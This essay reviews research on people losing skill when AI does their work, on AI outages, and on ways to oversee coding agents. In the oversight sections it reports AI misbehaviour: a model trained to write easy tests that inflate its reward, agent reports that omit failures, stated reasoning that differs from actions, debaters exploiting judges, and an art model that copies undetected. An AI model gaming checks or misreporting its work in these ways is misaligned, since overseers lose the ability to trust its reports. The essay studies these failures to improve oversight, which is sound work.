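The group without AI solved 65% of the final problems, and the group with only the assistant solved 62%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with the 6-point gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The assistants also behaved differently. Fewer than 40% of people in the assistant-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI group used theirs mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues had also told participants in advance that they would do the last problems alone, which gave participants a reason to practise.

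The feedback helped a little. People who received it asked for full answers less often. Together, the two groups with feedback solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it. The one-sided *p* is 0.03, so the effect is probably real but not certain. The points group's low score of 58% also makes the effect look larger. That group used the assistant on fewer problems than the group with the plain assistant but learned no more, so discouraging people from using an AI is evidently not enough to make them practise well.

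People who got feedback did about as well as those who had never had an AI. This took a message after every problem, and an engineer who uses an agent all day might soon stop reading such messages.

Telling people about the danger may not be enough over a longer period. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month experiment at chess clubs in which more than 200 students trained with an AI tutor that gave tips at important moments. Some of the students, chosen at random, also had a button they could press for help whenever they liked, including for the best next move. They used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for a move every three or four turns. In interviews they said they knew this would hurt their learning. Their play improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the students who got only the automatic tips, and a difference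 remained weeks after the training ended.

Both groups of students improved, so here too one group only gained less than the other. Every student had some AI help, so the experiment can't show whether automatic tips are better than playing without any.

### When an AI teaches more than practising alone

One kind of AI help did beat unaided practice. In *Coach not crutch*, which has not been peer reviewed, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of good professional writing, such as "less is more". One group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to the principles, a second group rewrote it alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and most did so again the next day.

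People who had practised with the AI tool wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations on the first test and 0.41 a day later, though they had put less effort into practising. In a later experiment, people who only read an AI-written letter improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so both groups seem to have learned from a good example.

GPT-4o marked the letters against the same five principles that the tool applied, which favours anyone who picked up the tool's style. But human readers also favoured people who had practised with the AI. When asked which of two writers was more likely to get an interview, they chose those people 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

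However, the writing tool was compared with a weak form of practice. On the second day, people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised. Their practice had consisted of rewriting one letter for about four minutes, without feedback on the result. In the fraction and puzzle experiments, people working alone saw the correct solution when they went wrong, and the engineers learning Trio could see when their code failed. The writing tool's advantage probably depended on the lack of such feedback, as the AI's did in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment on buildings. People who are debugging usually get feedback, because they can see whether the program still crashes.

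### Taking over in the middle

An outage can also happen halfway through a job, leaving a person to take over the agent's unfinished work. Chess players face a small version of this when an engine chooses one of their moves. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players, from amateurs to titled masters, play full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at some critical moments. In others, it only told players that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

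Both kinds of help improved play overall. But after the AI showed players a move, they made more mistakes in the moves that followed and took longer over them. After a warning alone, they played better in the following moves too, because they had stopped to think. The warning improved the critical move less than showing the move did, though strong players still got over 70% of the benefit. Weaker players got less, since a warning is little help to players who can't work out what to do.

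Poulidis and colleagues attribute the mistakes to interrupted thinking and reduced effort. The players may also have reached positions they had not planned for, without seeing the point of the move that took them there. If so, understanding the engine would have helped them carry on without it. But they would have needed to know only the purpose of one move, which the engine could explain in a sentence without teaching them how it chooses moves in general. The same goes for an engineer who inherits a half-finished code change. The experiment measured play within a single game, so it can't show whether either kind of help changed what players could do the next day.

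### What nobody has compared

Most of these experiments support a modest version of the third premise, which is that people who let an AI do the work usually learn less than people who do it themselves. They provide little evidence for or against the fourth premise, that learning the agent's strategy prevents the problem. The people who asked GPT-5 for hints learned about fractions, and the engineers who questioned their assistant learned about Trio, but neither group was studying how the AI picks its answers. Studying that would be of little use in fraction arithmetic, since a worked solution looks much the same whoever writes it.

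The letter writers came closer, because the tool followed five principles that they could read and then see applied in an example. But everyone in the experiment, including the people who practised alone, had taken the lesson on those principles. The tool's advantage therefore came from showing the principles applied in a finished letter, and a good letter by a human writer might have helped as much.

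A few experiments have designs that could test the premise more directly. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested people at noughts and crosses and another small game before and after training. One group saw explanations that compared their wrong moves with a program's choices, while the other studied similar positions without explanations. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) had 68 people play test games of chess before and after an engine suggested moves to them, with or without its reasons. The chess lessons in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also used recommended moves, but the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, to teach two standard tactics.

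Noughts and crosses is simple enough for a person to learn a complete strategy, but the work people give to a coding agent is not. The players also had not spent months relying on a program before they had to manage without it. To test the fourth premise with coding agents, researchers would need to find engineers who already depend on one, give some of them time to study its methods and others the same time to write code by hand, and then switch the agent off.

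## When AI is unavailable at work

Every few months, provider outages cut engineers off from their coding agents, though nobody has yet done this as an experiment. These outages test the first two premises of the unavailability argument, that agents are sometimes unavailable and that the work must then go on without a substitute. In a few workplaces, researchers have also measured how well people did without their usual AI.

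### How agents become unavailable

Most interruptions are short. Besides the September outage, Claude failed on 24 February 2026, when monitoring sites logged more than 4,700 reports at the peak, according to NDTV. It failed again one Sunday night in August. Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* reported that this fault affected four models (Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8), and one user warned that people who had left agents running overnight would find the work undone in the morning. Business Today's *Claude faces outage* described the outage as brief.

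An engineer who can wait out a short outage may still lose some work. After the September outage, Anthropic warned that its service might not have saved some messages people sent during it. Someone who took over a half-finished job could have lost part of the record of what the agent had been doing.

A provider can also withdraw one model and leave the others running. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, but it promised that its other models would keep working (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script got its last reply about four and a half hours after the order, then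 an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. Access returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

People can lose all their AI at once when the fault lies outside any one AI company. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. An office that loses its internet connection loses access to every model that doesn't run on its own computers. The computer scientist Catherine Menon, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, gives a cyber-attack on a hospital as an example.

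### A second system as the backup

An employer who worries about outages could pay for a second AI instead of keeping people in practice. A subscription costs little compared with the hours a whole team would spend practicing, and unlike skill, it doesn't fade with disuse. This argument is close to decisive when only one model is withdrawn, since users of Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 in minutes.

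A backup AI is less useful when it can fail for the same reason as the main one. As an invented example, suppose two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each service's downtime has a shared cause, such as a network failure, they are down together for about nine and a half hours. Opus 4.8 was a good backup in June, but in August it failed along with Fable 5. A model from another company would have helped in August but might have gone down in the Cloudflare failure, and neither model would help a hospital whose own computers were down.

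The second system also has to be good enough for the job, and someone has to oversee it. After a switch to another company's model, as after an update, what an engineer knows about the agent's mistakes may be out of date. The engineer may therefore have to check more of the substitute's work at first, which requires the coding skill that the backup was supposed to make unnecessary. A programmer can take ten minutes to set up another agent, but a doctor in the middle of an examination has to carry on without one.

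So the second premise is true of urgent work whose AI tools all depend on the same network, building or supplier, but false for a lot of office work, which can wait or go to another model.

### Four days without language models

People without any AI often avoid the work. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, an English teacher and a junior software developer.

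One participant had been "putting things off" and planned to start on them now that the study was over. Another gave up organising information, which she would usually have left to a model. Others accepted lower standards, such as less polished English in emails to a professor, or worked overtime because they had underestimated how long things would take. Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help, which they thought would be a burden. One said they usually got a second opinion by switching from ChatGPT to another chatbot, Grok. During the four days, some did ask people for help, and two found them more helpful than a model.

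Two people also showed signs of lacking skills. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug" after months of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. A student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She had failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it.

The participants also said that when they had to reason through their work themselves, they understood it better and felt more that it was their own. Oh et al. picked people who depended heavily on language models and recorded what they said about their work without measuring its quality, so the diaries can't show that anyone did worse than a similar person who had never used a model. The diaries are more informative about the second premise. The participants knew that the models would be back in four days,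 and much of their work could wait that long.

### Customer support during outages

The best measurements from real outages come from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered customers' questions by chat for a large business software company. The company gradually gave them an assistant, built on an OpenAI GPT language model, that read each chat and suggested replies. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, and by about 30% among the least skilled and least experienced.

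Nobody at the company chose the outages, so chats during them are easier to interpret than if workers had switched the assistant off themselves, which they might have done only for easy questions. Economists call such an outage a natural experiment because it divides people or periods into groups without regard to how well anyone would do, much as a coin toss would. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much load it could bear. The share of chats in which the assistant made no suggestion, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100% that morning. Some outages affected only people who logged in after a crash or relied on a particular server, while their colleagues still had help.

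The researchers compared the length of chats during outages with their length before workers had the assistant. Workers were 15% to 25% faster during outages, but they should have been slower if they had come to depend on the assistant and lost skill.

Learning alone can't explain that figure, because chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and losing it should not speed anyone up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their outage estimates are noisy, and that outages are rare and may have coincided with a different mix of questions. The pattern over time is more convincing. With the assistant working, chats got shorter at once and then changed little. During outages, workers who had had access for one month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those with three months of access were clearly faster. Gradual learning would produce that pattern.

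Workers who closely followed the assistant's suggestions in their first month soon became much faster, even during outages. Those who often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages than before they had the assistant, even after months with it.

This is the best field evidence for the fourth premise of the unavailability argument, that people learn things from the agent that they would not learn from ordinary practice. Workers who ignored the assistant also spent those months answering customers, so they had plenty of ordinary practice. But workers chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who were open to its suggestions may have been quicker to learn from anything. The workers' ordinary training was also poor. Managers reviewed a few chats a week and often just told workers to spend less time on each chat, whereas the assistant suggested a specific sentence to try,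 and the worker could see how the customer reacted.

The assistant had learned from the chats of the company's best workers, so its suggestions passed on their habits, such as asking more questions at the start or pausing to recap. New workers who copied these habits were learning how a good colleague handles a customer, which is not quite the agent's strategy, and nobody had to know how the language model chose its suggestions.

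The outage results cover only speed, because the researchers did not know whether each chat had solved the customer's problem. A worker who had learned to end chats quickly without helping anyone would look successful. The company's most skilled workers gave slightly worse answers when they had the assistant, and the researchers could not tell whether those answers improved again during outages.

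### Colonoscopy in Poland

Experienced doctors appear to have done worse without AI after they had started working with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can watch the same video and mark possible growths. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. This let them compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool arrived.

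Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study covered 1,443 unaided examinations, 795 in the three months before and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

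Other explanations are harder to exclude. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods, and that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. But the share of women fell from 62% before the tool arrived to 55% afterwards, which should have raised detection, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. A difference that nobody recorded could still account for the fall, and there may well be one.

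The doctors may also have been busier, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. If the doctors had started to pull it out faster, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

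Another objection, from Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, is that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which they find "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". This objection is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection rate both fell by about a fifth, but the sample was too small to be sure of the drop in adenomas per examination, from 0.54 to 0.43. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

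The researchers had thought there might be a small effect, and the size of the fall surprised them. According to The Hospitalist, they said the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The difference between centres could be partly chance, since a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do less well in the next three.

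Osmani doubts that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues offers some support for this. It found that people's eyes travel less far across the video when an AI is marking it. A doctor used to waiting for marks may keep waiting when there is no AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this change reallocation, meaning that doctors practise spotting growths less and give more attention to other parts of the examination. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as only generating a hypothesis.

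A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor has lost a skill or stopped using it, but the difference matters to the hospital. A doctor who has stopped using the skill may need only a reminder to search the whole picture, while one who has lost it needs retraining.

### A follow-up in Norway

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a larger Norwegian one, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they had it, and after it was gone. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

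| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 who had done more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The confidence intervals include falls in the odds of up to 21% for the less experienced doctors and 24% for the others, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

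But this study could have missed some kinds of harm. It had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first. They would normally have improved in that time, so a flat result could hide slower learning. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the tool and may never have relied on it. A count that starts at 5 millimetres also wouldn't show the harm if relying on AI mainly makes doctors overlook the smallest growths.

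The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors worked without it on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland might have disappeared once the doctors had been without AI for a while. That would be reassuring for a hospital that decides to stop using AI, but less so for one worried about outages, which affect people who, like the Polish doctors, have been using AI until recently.

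Few other studies address this question. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after an AI tool was introduced, though doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

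### Why the results might differ

The support workers were mostly learning from the AI, while the Polish doctors had little left to learn from it. The workers also received an expert's answer as text, which they could read, try out and reuse with the next customer. The doctors saw a mark on a screen showing where to look this time, which gave them nothing to remember. If this explanation is right, AI help leaves people better off when it shows a novice how an expert would do the job, and worse off when it does part of an expert's job without explanation. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies also differ in the work, the country, the duration and what the researchers measured.

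A three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers counts against the part about novices (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026, *When AI performs, what remains?*). AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. But on a later task without AI, mainly the senior lawyers benefited from having used it, and the juniors showed no average gain.

| People | What the AI gave them | Later, without AI |
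|---|---|---|
| Support workers, many of them new | Suggested replies | Faster, if they had followed the suggestions |
| Junior patent lawyers | Help with drafts | No average gain |
| Senior patent lawyers | Help with drafts | Better |
| Less experienced Norwegian doctors | Marks on a screen | No clear change |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors | Marks on a screen | No clear change |
| Experienced Polish doctors | Marks on a screen | Found fewer adenomas |

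These results fit the part about text better than the part about experience. Every group that improved had received written help, and no group clearly improved after receiving marks. Senior lawyers may have gained more than juniors because they could tell which of the AI's phrases were worth keeping, just as only a grandmaster could make sense of AlphaZero's bishop moves. New support workers could judge this more easily than junior lawyers, who don't find out as quickly whether a patent claim will hold up as support workers learn from a customer's reaction whether a reply has worked.

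Researchers could test the hypothesis within one hospital. They could randomly assign some doctors to a tool that marks growths and others to a tool that also adds a sentence about the features that identify each growth, then switch both off. If the second group did better unaided, those doctors would have learned something about adenomas from the explanations, but nothing about how the tool had found them.

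### What years of automation do

None of these studies followed people for more than a few years, but older kinds of automation have had longer to affect people's skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Deskilling is the natural reading here, since "forgotten" implies that they once knew how.

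Rinta-Kahila advises people to notice how much they hand over to AI, question its output, and understand exactly how generative models work. The accountants' experience supports the first recommendation better than the last. They no longer knew how to do the accounts, and an exact understanding of the software would have helped only if it included the steps for doing them.

Airline pilots offer the best-known comparison, because they have flown with automation for decades. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but had become worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. But Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual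 skills.

If pilots are a guide, engineers who use a coding agent may still be able to write a loop but find it much harder to work out why a large program has crashed, or what to check first. Likewise, in Anthropic's trial with the Trio library, the engineers who had used an assistant did worst on questions about finding bugs. But those engineers were new to the library, and nobody has measured the gradual loss of existing skills in software. Margondai and colleagues found only company data on code and self-reports.

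Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and keep separate records of how well doctors do with it and without it. Bainbridge gave similar advice for control rooms. A software team could do the same, and the pilots' results suggest using the time to find the cause of an unexplained fault, since writing a routine function by hand would exercise the skill least likely to have faded. The records matter as much as the practice, because the Polish doctors' detection rate had fallen by a fifth within three months, and nobody could know this until someone compared their unaided examinations.

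## Ways to oversee an agent without learning its strategy

Practising with the AI switched off helps people do the work themselves, but they also have to oversee the agent while it is running. According to the overruling argument, they need to learn its strategy to do this, so any other method of oversight that works just as well counts against the argument.

### Agents that are hard to follow

The strategies of current agents built on language models are harder to learn than those of the tanks and robots in the experiments, partly because a single job can take dozens of steps. This makes other methods of oversight more attractive.

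*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download the code and start a server. The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone who knew the task could see that renaming the account was a mistake, even though months of studying the agent might not have enabled them to predict it.

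Mitchell and colleagues describe further obstacles. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can read them. When one agent plans, another acts and a third evaluates the work, important information can get lost between them before a person sees it. Many agents write out their reasoning as they go, but the stated reasons don't always match what drove the action, so a person who studied them could learn a strategy that the agent doesn't follow. Some agents' reports also leave out failures.

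### How oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues' main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who has to approve one request after another eventually stops paying attention to their content. The person's own skills also fade from disuse, as Bainbridge warned.

Dhanorkar and colleagues studied experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. These shortcuts save time and often work. But believing that an agent would follow its plan gave the developers a reason to check less. A simple and partly wrong idea of an agent's strategy may therefore be worse for an overseer than no idea at all.

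Mitchell and colleagues also fear that the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well and use it in further training. Tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could produce more such summaries, and the next overseers would have even less reason to look closely. This is a prediction, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites for declining ability is self-reported, and some comes from brain recordings of people who were writing essays rather than overseeing anything.

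One of the three opposing views the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to keep track of its plan as it acts. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. These points show that overseeing agents is harder to learn, but not that people can't learn it.

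Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and long sessions wear both down. The experiments on explanations support them, since many participants hardly read what they were shown.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the last view, that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has shown this is possible, and that rules such as Article 14 require oversight anyway. Developers also rely on people's ratings to train these systems, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful.

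Most of the remedies in the paper don't involve learning the agent's strategy. Employers could have overseers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, or explicitly confirm any step with serious consequences before the agent takes it. They could also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Training would cover error knowledge, meaning the kinds of errors to expect. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to measure what share an overseer catches, which is otherwise hard because nobody knows how many real errors went unnoticed.

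However, Mitchell and colleagues expect overseers to keep track of what an agent is trying to do and how far it has got. That is less than knowing its strategy, but it is still a lot to ask of someone who approves actions all day.

### Checking the result

An overseer can avoid much of this work by judging what the agent produces. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes having AI systems build a mobile app. He knew what the app should let people do, but not the programming language or how such apps are built. He tested whether he could do each task in the specification, and the AI systems sent him screenshots with the reasons for their choices. When some text was too small, he told them that screen had to be readable at a glance, and later versions had to meet this requirement too.

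This is one person's account of his own project, with no comparison, but it shows that this kind of oversight requires knowing what a good result is, even if the overseer couldn't produce it. Lumbroso acknowledges that he could verify whether the app served its purpose but could only read and question the reasons for technical choices. He would probably have missed a security flaw that didn't affect any task in the specification.

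Tests have the same limitation, because they detect only the problems that someone thought to test for. They are even less useful if the agent writes them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, rewarding it both for valid tests and for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any code would pass. Its rewards went up, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

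A check at the end can also come too late. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude, a language model, read each run's full record and located the original error. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the failure became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. By then, a real agent might have sent a message or made a payment that nobody could take back.

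But an overseer could often have noticed sooner. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues think that three measures would have covered most of the failures:

- an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored;
- a fixed statement, agreed at the start, of what the job includes and what counts as finished;
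- repeated checks of the agent's beliefs against the actual state of its files and accounts.

A person could use any of these methods without knowing why the agent had ignored the evidence. In the Alex Turner case, a statement of the job would have been enough to rule out the name change. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been less effective, fixing only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the agent would have resumed the same bad plan.

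Nobody has tested these measures on the runs, so their success is only estimated from a language model's reading of the records. The study also covered only failed runs. A judge that objects whenever it finds contrary evidence might stop many runs that would have succeeded, and if agents usually succeed, those wrongly stopped runs could outweigh the errors it catches.

### Answering parts of the task separately

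Another approach is to have people make their judgements before they see the AI's answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who hadn't seen the AI's answer made good tiebreakers because they rejected fewer of its correct answers. If a question is too hard for people to answer whole, they might still be able to answer parts of it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with questions on subjects including science, long stories and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. On the main test set, the language model GPT-5-mini answered 69% of questions correctly, and the majority vote of ordinary people was correct on 50%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even always choosing the better of the two answers would add only about nine points to the AI's score. The best automatic rule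 chose between them based on how confident each was, and it added 0.4 points.

The researchers then tried two ways of helping people with 122 questions on which the AI was unsure. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split each question into parts, answered them, and asked people for help with the parts it was less sure about. It then combined everything into a final answer.

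| Help | Correct where the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Correct where the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| AI's two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the AI's answers helped people mostly where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the five-point gain could easily be chance, and people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Splitting the questions did not make people lean towards the AI in this way, but it didn't clearly help them either. Overall, splitting produced correct answers 26% of the time, compared with 28% for people without help and 38% for the AI alone.

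The experiment also didn't cleanly test the effect of hiding the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues write that people answered the parts without viewing the model's answers, but their interface showed the AI's proposed answer to each part, though not an answer to the whole question.

Splitting worked best when a question depended on several separate facts that people could look up. On 20 such questions, it led to 11 correct answers, compared with 9 from people without help and 6 from the AI. It failed completely on the 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get someone to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into questions about weeds, plants and cats, but included none about whether the tutor was trustworthy. On a larger set of similar conversations, people who judged the whole exchange without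 help were correct 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the AI.

The person or program that splits the task therefore decides what people get to judge. An overseer can answer the parts without knowing how the agent works, but someone has to understand the task's purpose well enough to notice when the most important question is missing. The participants were also not experts, and trained people might add more on technical questions.

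### Rewarding steps that people endorse in advance

Developers can also train an agent so that it has less reason to adopt strategies people don't understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for whatever eventually works, including long plans that nobody anticipated. The agent's estimate for an action *a* in situation *s* has two parts:

reward(*s*, *a*) + expected future rewards

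Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace the second term with an overseer's judgement:

reward(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens after the agent acts. The agent can still follow a long plan, but it learns the plan from steps that made sense to the overseer. The method's full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the agent looks only one step ahead and the overseer looks further.

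In the programming experiment, easy tests led to a reward only at the next step, when the code passed them. MONA ignored this later reward when training the model's choice of tests, so training no longer encouraged easy ones. On average over ten training runs of each method, the model trained with MONA received lower rewards in training than the model trained the ordinary way, but its code did better on the separate set of good tests. The overseer didn't have to detect the trick or even know that it was possible.

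MONA restricts the agent to strategies that people can follow, as Bainbridge's remedy does for machines in control rooms. The overseer still has to know the task well enough to judge whether a step is likely to help.

An agent trained with MONA would miss good ideas that its overseer doesn't recognize as good, along with the bad ones. For example, an overseer who had to judge AlphaGo's surprising shoulder hit in advance would probably not have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They proposed it for future systems with abilities far beyond people's.

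MONA also doesn't stop an agent from winning undeserved approval with a single action, such as a flattering answer. Basing approval on how similar actions turned out, as overseers may be tempted to do, weakens MONA's protection. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that the more approval depends on results, the closer the method may come to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Only a developer can use MONA, because it changes how the agent learns. A company that buys access to an agent could ask its staff to approve every step in advance, but they would soon face the stream of requests that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

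### Letting AI systems argue

A person who can't find the flaw in an AI's work may recognise it when another AI points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Exposing the other side's mistakes helps a system win. The judge must be able to weigh the arguments, but doesn't have to know the answer beforehand or understand how either system works.

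*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for conflicting statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose the statement they believed, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

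The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy, but people began at 41.3% because many held a false belief about the subject. If the debates had only made everyone unsure enough to guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The group that heard a single AI also began about ten points higher, so it had less room to improve.

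Other results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy in judging COVID-19 claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, and did better than a single AI adviser. Debate helped people who doubted the scientific consensus about as much as people who accepted it. But Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate worked more reliably when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without this advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own. AI systems trained to win debates have also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

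Carro and colleagues' results suggest caution about replacing a tired human judge with a cheaper AI. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

In all these experiments, people judged whether a statement was true. The overseer of a coding agent has to judge actions, often many in an hour, and can't read 600 words of argument about each. Debate would therefore work better for occasional serious decisions, such as whether to let the agent change a customer database, than for routine approvals.

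### When someone must know what the agent knows

These methods can all fail if the agent knows something important that the overseer can't find out. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this the problem of *informed oversight*, and it is the best argument that no procedure can fully make up for not understanding an agent.

One of his examples is an AI trained to make original art. The overseer can't tell an original picture from a copy of an obscure one, so both earn the same reward. If copying is easier, training will favour copying, even though the AI has the information to tell which picture is a copy. Checking the picture more carefully won't help an overseer who has never seen the original.

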